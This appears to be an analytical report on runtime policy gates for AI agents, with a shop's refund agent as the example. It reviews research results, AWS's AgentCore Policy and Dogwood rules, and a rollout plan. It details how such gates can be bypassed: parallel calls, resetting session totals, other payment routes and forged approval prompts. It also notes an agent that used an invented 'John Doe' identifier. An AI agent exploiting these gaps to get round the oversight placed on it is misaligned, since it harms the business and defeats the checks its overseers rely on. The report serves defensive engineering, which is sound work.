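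| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which a judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

With the guard, the number of forbidden calls that the agents carried out fell from at least 33 to zero. Feedback increased the number of blocked actions that the agents later completed properly from 34 to 48. It also improved task success over a bare refusal for four of the five models, but success fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. Each task ran only once in each condition, so some of these differences may be noise.

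The guard reduced task success slightly, and feedback recovered about half of the loss. These results also show that safe success is not always below 5%. With feedback, 70.9% of runs succeeded and 6.5% had a violation, so at least 64.4% succeeded without one. But the judge was one of the five tested models, so it graded its own runs too, and it was probably more lenient than Sah and colleagues' audit.

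A guard also can't help an agent do its job if the rules permit no way to do it. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues barred the agents from changing any data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Agents also did better after informative refusals in other tests. *MetaPermit* (2026) reran 70 attack cases with one model. After a block, the agent completed the user's task 50.0% of the time with structured feedback, 32.5% with a generic refusal and 34.9% with no feedback. The sample is too small to rule out chance. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) studied ordinary tool errors. When a permission was missing, agents fixed the problem in 53% of trials if the message named the login tool and in 28% if it said "Please re-authorize to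 continue."

An agent could also receive a permitted alternative along with the refusal. Sankar and colleagues' software searches for a small change to the blocked call, such as a lower amount, and proves that the rules allow it. It found such a change for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, though the agents in the experiment did not receive these corrections. Agent-C, a system that Dantas and colleagues describe in their survey, steers the model to a compliant call while the model is still writing it. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

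*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before it acts. A program checks the plan against the rules, and if the agent is blocked, it can look up which steps are still permitted. On 207 tasks with four models, task success averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternatives, with no violations. The absence of violations is close to automatic, because *Soteria* enforces the same rules that define a violation. The plan also guides the agent before any block, so better recovery from blocks can't account for the whole gain in task success.

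### Milliseconds and tokens

Checking a rule in code takes very little time. Ferrando timed AgenticRV on an Apple M3 Pro laptop processor. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight, so each monitor after the first added about 0.08 milliseconds. In a conversation with ten tool calls, eight monitors would add about 9 milliseconds in total, which a customer waiting several seconds for the model would not notice.

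The monitors in this test returned an answer immediately, without evaluating any rule. They ran in the same process as the agent and handled one operation at a time. Ferrando left out start-up time, remote monitors, simultaneous requests and delays in calls over MCP or Agent2Agent. For the shop, these would probably matter far more than what he measured. If looking up an approval in a database on another machine took 20 milliseconds, that alone would be about 35 times the 0.57 milliseconds. Refunds would also have to wait for one another when they update the day's total.

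Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems. Only AgentSpec had a time reported in milliseconds, with each check taking under 3 milliseconds. No study in their survey measured how enforcement affected total task time.

Using a language model as the verifier takes much more computation. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the average rose from about 32,000 tokens per run to over 80,000. The planner accounts for some of the increase, but no design had a planner without a verifier, so the verifier's share is unknown.

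### How far to trust these numbers

Dantas and colleagues rate evidence with GRADE, a scale from medical research that runs from High to Very Low. They rate the evidence that enforcement reduces safe success as Very Low, which means that further studies would probably produce a substantially different figure. They lowered the rating by one level for weaknesses in the study, such as the lack of confidence intervals for its main figures, by another because the study covers a single narrow benchmark, and by a third because the claim rests on one study.

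Even this rating seems generous. It treats the direction of the effect as established, but safe success never fell in Sah and colleagues' results. The survey also says agents use invented identifiers when a monitor blocks the legitimate route. But the "John Doe" search came from an agent with no verifier, so a block can't have caused it.

The survey found no independent replication of the original figures. It cites two other benchmarks with a similar gap between safe actions and safe tasks. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint, with no monitor blocking its actions. The later studies described here use different rules and checkers, so they don't replicate the original either.

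The survey's main search ended in May 2026, before *Reason Less, Verify More* came out. That study would probably not rate much higher by the same criteria. It reports confidence intervals and repeats its main test, but its positive result comes from one team and one set of 50 tasks.

### An experiment that could settle it

Since recordings can't always show how an agent reacts to a block, the experiment needs live agents, including current models, that all attempt the same tasks under the same rules in five conditions:

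- The monitor records violations but blocks nothing.
- It blocks and says only that the call did not run.
- It blocks and names the failed condition.
- It blocks, names the failed condition and suggests a permitted next step.
- A language model applies the same rules from a written version, and the agent receives the failed condition in the same format.

Researchers should finalize the rules before they see the test tasks, and report tasks that call for a refusal separately from tasks that call for a change. They should count violations using a separate set of rules, because a monitor always looks perfect when judged by its own rules. *NOMOS* (2026) does this with independent sets of 16 rules for airline tasks and 11 for retail tasks. Feedback messages should appear at the same point in the conversation each time, since *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that identical feedback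 can lead to different behaviour depending on where it appears and how much of the failed exchange the agent still sees.

If about 70% of runs succeed, such a test would need roughly 1,300 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in success rate. Repeated runs of the same 50 tasks are not independent, so the researchers would also need many more tasks.

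If the language model checked as well as the code did, the type of checker could not explain the conflict. If the gains appeared only in tasks where the agent should refuse, gates would be preventing damage without helping agents recover. A shop that owes most of its customers the refunds they request would then get little of the 12-point gain.

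## What production tools enforce and what they still lack

Researchers built most of the gates described so far for their own experiments, but companies can also buy one. In the common commercial design, a gateway receives each tool call and passes it to a policy engine, which checks the call against written rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Developers write the rules in a language such as Cedar or Rego, which the open-source engine Open Policy Agent uses. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) calls Cedar and Open Policy Agent expressive and widely deployed, but points out that they evaluate each request without regard to earlier ones.

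Other controls usually surround the gateway. A sandbox stops the agent's code from connecting to the payment service directly. Limited credentials reduce the damage if it connects anyway, because the agent's account can read orders but not pay. An approval prompt lets a person review risky actions before they run. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) describes how limited credentials and approval prompts fail. Developers give a calendar tool administrator rights over a whole workspace, and reviewers who face hundreds of actions a minute start approving them without reading. Attackers can also forge a prompt, so that a person approves one action and the software performs another.

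AWS sells the gateway design as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (AgentCore Policy), which it fully released in March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Since August, rules written in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar, can also refer to earlier events. Microsoft, Red Hat and Arcjet also offer tools for agents, and these may not share the limits of AWS's product.

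### One refund through the gateway

Suppose the shop puts its payment tool behind AWS's gateway, and the model requests the $120 refund on order 4417:

1. The shop's application sends the call to the gateway with a session ID and a token that identifies the caller.
2. The policy engine retrieves the events it has recorded for that session.
3. It evaluates the rules. Any matching "forbid" rule denies the call. Otherwise a single matching "permit" rule allows it, and if no rule matches, the engine denies it.
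4. If the engine allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment tool. When the tool succeeds, the gateway records a "response" event. A denied call goes into the history as an "error".

In simplified Dogwood, the shop's rules might look like this:

```
permit refund
when { amount < 500 };

forbid refund
unless temporal {
  !refund::response{ same order, same amount }
  since within 24h
  check_approval::response{ same order, same amount,
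                            approved: true }
};
```

The first rule resembles AWS's refund example and needs only the current call. The second uses the SINCE operator from the shop's formula. It blocks a refund unless a check in the last 24 hours found an approval for the same order and amount, and no matching refund has succeeded since that check. The shop also has to permit `check_approval`, because if the engine denies that call, the history contains an error instead of a response, and the second rule never finds a match.

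The agent has to use the `check_approval` tool to look up the approval in the approval system, because the supervisor's own action would not appear in the agent's history. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the gateway identifies a session by both its ID and the caller's identity, so two people who send the same ID get separate histories. The tool's result still counts as evidence because the gateway records what the tool returned, not what the model wrote about it.

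This arrangement still leaves gaps. The 24 hours run from the lookup, so an approval from March counts as recent if the agent looks it up today. A second lookup after the refund also renews the permission. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* contains a similar rule for one-time approvals of money transfers, and its table of expected decisions allows a second transfer after a new approval call. That is correct only if each call creates a new approval rather than reading an old one.

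Parallel calls open another gap. A refund that the payment service is still processing has no response event, so the approval still counts as unused when a second, identical call arrives. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports AWS's warning about this, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because there are no responses yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. For approvals, AWS advises callers to wait for one response before sending the next request, but an agent may ignore the advice.

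The shop can close most of these gaps in the approval system. In one indivisible step, the tool can check that an approval is unused and less than a day old, mark it as used, and return "approved", so that no later lookup in any conversation can return "approved" for it again. For parallel calls, the shop can put the approval number in the refund call and forbid a second request with the same number. A failed payment would then use up the approval, and the supervisor would have to issue a new one.

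### A daily cap that starts again

AgentCore Policy can add up amounts, but only within one session. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, so an agent with a $500 refund limit per session could refund $5,000 over ten conversations. The caller also chooses the session ID and can reset the total by starting a new session. AWS says a limit of this kind "is not a security control against a determined caller".

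The shop could use one session for all its customers if the agent always called the gateway under the same identity, but AWS advises against sharing a session so broadly. Each session can also handle only one authorization request at a time.

Adding or updating a rule about past events also clears the history. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the change ends the policy engine's active sessions because their records may no longer match the rules. If the shop has refunded $450 by noon and then edits any such rule, the total returns to zero. The agent could then refund another $500 that afternoon, bringing the day's refunds to $950.

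The window also covers the last 24 hours rather than the calendar day. A cap on every 24-hour period keeps each day under $500, but it would refuse some refunds that the shop's rule permits. For all these reasons, the total belongs in the shop's own database, where one command can check and increase it.

### Seven sample rules for a bank

HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reproduces a tutorial by three AWS employees. It gives seven requirements for an agent that trades on behalf of a bank's clients, with a Dogwood rule for each. At least as reposted, three of the rules do something different from their requirement:

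| Requirement | Effect of the printed rule |
|---|---|
| The portfolio in a trade must be one that the client lookup returned | Compares a profile number in the two calls' inputs and never reads what the lookup returned |
| Trades in one session may total at most $60,000 | Adds up a cost field in requests for market prices, not in trades |
| The agent may not trade after 15 minutes without contact with an adviser | Permits trades unless there was contact in the last 15 minutes, the reverse of the requirement |

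A wider problem is that most of the rules are separate permits for the same action, so the agent needs to satisfy only one of them. The rule about approvals permits any trade under $25,000, so a $15,000 trade would go through even without a recent price and even after the session had passed $60,000. According to the tutorial, a request goes ahead only if all policies permit it, but AWS explains permit evaluation differently in its Cedar documentation.

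The shop could make the same mistake by writing its approval rule as a second permit, because the first permit would still allow every refund under $500, approved or not. A restriction has to be a forbid rule or an added condition in the original permit. AWS's documentation uses forbid rules for its caps and rate limits, which avoids the problem.

Software can catch some errors of this kind. AWS lets customers describe a rule in English. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service then drafts the formal rule, checks it against the list of tools and looks for conditions that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy. But InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not work on temporal conditions, which is AWS's stated reason for making Dogwood a separate language. The shop would lose the analysis for its approval rule, where a mistake is easiest to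 make, and would have to rely on short test traces that a supervisor has judged.

### Failures, proofs and quotas

AWS claims that the gateway is tamper-proof regardless of what the model does. This claim covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so an agent with another route to the payment service could bypass the gateway without tampering with it.

AWS also reports proofs about Cedar's specification in Lean, the language Tether's developers used for their monitor, and tests that compare the specification with the program in use. Dogwood converts a temporal condition into an extra field of the request, which the interpreter fills in from the history before Cedar decides. Proofs about Cedar therefore do not establish that the field's value is correct.

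AWS's overview does not explain what happens to a call when the policy engine is unavailable. Its page on temporal policies warns that enforcement "fails" if the gateway lacks a certain permission, but does not say whether calls then go through or stop. If a call has no session ID, AWS's documentation says it fails with an error, while HKU SPACE's text says the gateway generates an ID, which would mean the call is checked against an empty history. The shop can answer all three questions in an afternoon by causing each failure in a test account.

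A policy engine can hold at most 25 temporal rules, each with up to three temporal operators and a window of up to 24 hours. A rule such as "no refund within 30 days of a chargeback" exceeds that window, so the chargeback would need to be recorded outside the engine.

Dogwood is also available under an open-source licence, but AWS offers the reference interpreter only for exploring and testing the language. A company that wanted to run its own version would have to supply trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a way of keeping each customer's history separate. InfoQ sums this up as building an event log that one can trust, without which the policies are worthless. (AWS has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine.)

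### The product beside the prototypes

| Feature | AgentCore Policy | Research prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that depend on history | Events of one session, up to 24 hours back | AgenticRV's temporal monitors; Tether's labels on files and on the agent's memory |
| Provenance | A rule can require an argument to equal an earlier tool's output | FIDES and CaMeL also label values that the agent derives from others |
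| Proof of the monitor's code | AWS claims proofs for Cedar's specification and tests of the code against it | Tether has proofs of its policy, but only tests of the step that traces commands |
| Concurrent tasks | One authorization at a time per session, no totals across sessions | Zheng and colleagues' guard rechecks its conditions within the write |
| Recovery after a crash | Not documented | Cordon leaves a message for review if it may already have gone out |
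| Delegation to other agents | The session and the original caller's identity follow the request within one AWS account and Region | Multi-CaMeL passes data labels from agent to agent |
| Performance under load | Not documented; customers can measure the delay themselves | AgenticRV added under a millisecond, in a test without simultaneous requests |

The right-hand column draws on seven separate systems, so it does not describe anything a company could install. The product's advantage is that it runs as a service and covers calls to tools, other agents and models at a single point.

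Provenance is probably the largest practical difference. AWS's approach would protect the shop's customer data by forbidding outside messages once the agent has read a customer's record, as in AWS's example of a healthcare agent. But the refund agent reads such a record in almost every conversation, so it could rarely email a courier. A rule can also call a detector that searches the message for sensitive information. This would block fewer emails, but the detector may miss a rephrased address. Labels like those in FIDES would catch the rephrased address if every tool attached them.

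Performance under load matters more for temporal rules than for Cedar alone because, according to InfoQ, the time to evaluate a temporal condition can grow with the length of the event log. AWS plans to add clock-based time windows to Dogwood, as well as rules about what must eventually happen and rules for handovers and locks between agents.

### Two proposals for what a tool should do

Tallam wants a policy engine to check the whole chain of delegation, not just the last caller. Suppose a supervisor may refund up to $500 and lets the customer-service agent refund up to $200. That agent passes a job to a payment agent, whose own account could pay $1,000. In Tallam's model, the payment agent may do only what every member of the chain is allowed to do, so it can refund at most $200. If an attacker's text persuades it to refund $400, the engine blocks the refund. AWS's signed token carries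 the original caller's identity and the list of services the request passed through, but the documentation does not describe any automatic reduction in authority along the way.

The five "planes" in Tallam's title are parts of a company's infrastructure. The reasoning plane makes one decision with all the context, and the network, identity, endpoint and data planes carry it out. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from planning to writing the audit record. It can allow, deny, pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer or roll back an action.

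Tallam built only the core of the policy engine and proposes the rest. In tests of that core, authority never grew along a chain, the evidence could always be reconstructed, and a decision took under ten microseconds. That speed matters little to the shop, where a single database lookup may take a thousand times as long. Tallam argues for four correctness invariants without formally proving them, analyzes seven threats only in theory, and leaves a test with live agents to others.

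Dogwood seems to weaken Tallam's argument that it is a "pathology" to feed a session's history into an engine that judges single requests. Dogwood does roughly that when it fills in a Cedar field from past events, and AWS sells the result. However, AWS admits that this approach slows evaluation and loses automated analysis, which partly supports Tallam's objection.

Errico's AARM is a specification of what such a system must do, for others to implement. An AARM system intercepts each action, collects the session context, evaluates the action, enforces the decision and writes a tamper-evident receipt. It can run at a gateway, inside the agent's code, in the operating system's kernel or in the vendor's product.

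Errico sorts actions into four classes:

- forbidden actions, which the system always blocks
- actions that policy allows but the context makes suspicious, such as an outside email just after the agent has read customer data
- actions that policy denies by default but the context justifies, such as deleting records after the user asked to "clean up my test data"
- actions that the system defers because the context does not settle the matter

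AgentCore Policy intercepts calls, keeps a history and logs its decisions. However, it can only allow or deny calls, and its conditions match recorded events rather than what the user meant.

The third class would be dangerous for refunds. A system that judged intent from the conversation might lift the default denial because a customer claimed to have a manager's approval. Errico mentions an extra approval as an alternative, and the shop's payments should require at least that.

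### Whether the gate is still fit for use

A gate that works now may fail later if somebody connects a new tool or moves the approval system. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, propose a way to keep the assessment of a control up to date. They studied RepoAudit, a program that uses a language model to look for bugs in code. A software team that uses RepoAudit's findings to decide whether to accept a code change needs to know that RepoAudit still works.

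The method represents the claim about a control as a tree, with tests as its leaves. Each test accepts only evidence that is recent, intact and from the current configuration. The tree combines the test scores as a weighted average, and the verdict is pass, pass with exceptions, fail or inconclusive. When the configuration changes, the old evidence no longer counts, and the verdict is inconclusive until new evidence arrives. The company's policy then determines whether to block or to go ahead under a recorded exception.

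For the shop, the claim at the top could be "the gate upholds the approval rule", with four tests of equal weight:

- A refund without an approval fails.
- A second refund on one approval fails.
- Approvals reach the monitor.
- The agent can't pay by another route.

If the first three of a claim's four branches score 1 and the last scores 0, the average is 0.75, which would pass a threshold of 0.7 even though the agent can bypass the gate. Lupo and colleagues therefore let a policy mark some branches as mandatory, and the whole claim fails if any of them fails.

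An experiment on 80 stored runs of RepoAudit measured how quickly a verdict updates after a policy change. The longest delay was 1.1 milliseconds. Updating 1,000 separate verdicts took at most 1.62 seconds, within the 5-second limit set beforehand. These times cover only the calculation on stored evidence, on one computer, and exclude running RepoAudit or its model. The experiment did not test whether RepoAudit finds bugs or whether the verdicts were right.

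The experiment times only the averaging of a few scores, which is predictably fast. It leaves out the new test conversations that would take up the shop's time after a change of model. The rule about admissible evidence seems more useful, because it prevents clean results from before a change from counting as evidence about the changed agent. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate lapses after similar changes, but here software would detect the change and withdraw the verdict automatically. The method has not yet been tested with a gate on live tool calls.

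### The work a deployment adds

A shop that buys a gateway still has to find every route by which money can leave. Besides the refund tool, there may be store credit, a staff dashboard and an old program that pays refunds in batches overnight. A list made from memory will miss some. The shop can check the list by comparing the payment provider's records with the gateway's log each day, since any payment without a matching release in the log took another route.

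Delegation can also create a way around the rules. AWS's temporal rules do not control requests between a gateway and an agent in a different account or Region. Within one account, a request that passes through other software loses its session unless that software forwards AWS's token. If the gateway does not authenticate callers, everyone who sends the same session ID shares one history, and AWS calls temporal rules "advisory only" for such gateways.

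The shop should manage the rules like other software, storing each version with its test traces and logging which version made each decision. Otherwise, nobody will be able to explain months later why the gate refused a refund. Editing the rules ends open sessions, so the next call in each one fails with a conflict error. The application then has to start a new session and check the approval again, so it is best to edit the rules when traffic is low. If the approval tool has already claimed the approval, it must also be able to release or reissue it.

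Making an exception to a forbid rule takes two steps in Cedar and Dogwood. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to accounts under fraud review, and a manager needs to release one. Adding a permit rule alone won't allow the refund, because a forbid rule always overrides a permit. The developer has to add an exception for the manager to the forbid rule's "unless" clause. That clause only lifts the ban, so a permit rule still has to match the refund.

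The agent should have no means of changing the monitor, its rules or its records.

### From watching to blocking

The shop can introduce its approval rule in four stages. AWS supports this with a log-only setting, which records a rule's decisions without enforcing them. AWS says the setting can apply to the whole engine or to a single rule, so the $500 limit on single refunds can stay in force while the approval rule is being tested. The numbers below are suggestions for a shop of this size, not an industry standard.

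| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The gateway records every call, and nobody acts on the approval rule's verdicts | For 30 days, each payment in the provider's records matches one logged call with its order, amount and approval number |
| Replay | Developers run the rule on recorded refunds and on short traces they wrote themselves | The rule agrees with the supervisor on every written trace and flags none of 300 legitimate refunds |
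| Warn | The rule runs live and alerts a supervisor, but payments still go out | For 30 days, every planted refund without an approval raises an alarm, and false alarms stay at one a week or fewer |
| Block | The gate refuses unapproved refunds | To stay in this stage: no payment lacks an approval, and wrongly refused customers get their money within five days |

The observation stage is long because the shop makes few refunds. At an average of $40 each, the daily cap allows at most 12 refunds a day, so collecting 300 takes at least 25 days. If the rule flags none of them, then by the earlier formula it would wrongly stop under 1% of legitimate refunds, or about one customer every eight days at worst. The developers should add an approval from last week and two simultaneous calls to the traces that the supervisor judged when the shop wrote the rule, since ordinary traffic may contain neither.

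During the warning stage, staff should submit the test refunds through every route they know of, using the shop's test accounts. If a test refund raises no alarm on one route, there is a gap in coverage that no replay could have revealed. The shop should also measure the slowest decisions at its busiest hour, when a delay is most likely to make the payment call time out.

The first three stages never refuse the agent anything, so they don't show how it behaves after a refusal. A live comparison would take about seven months at 12 refunds a day, because detecting a five-point change in safe success takes about 1,300 runs with the gate and 1,300 without. Running the live model with simulated customers and a copy of the shop's database can supply those runs in a few days. I would want that result before switching to blocking, and would delay the switch if safe success fell by more than five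 points.

Once the gate is blocking actions, the shop must put each new model, tool or version of the rule through the replay stage, keeping the old rule in force in the meantime. If a payment ever goes out without an approval, staff should take over all refunds until somebody finds out how it got through.
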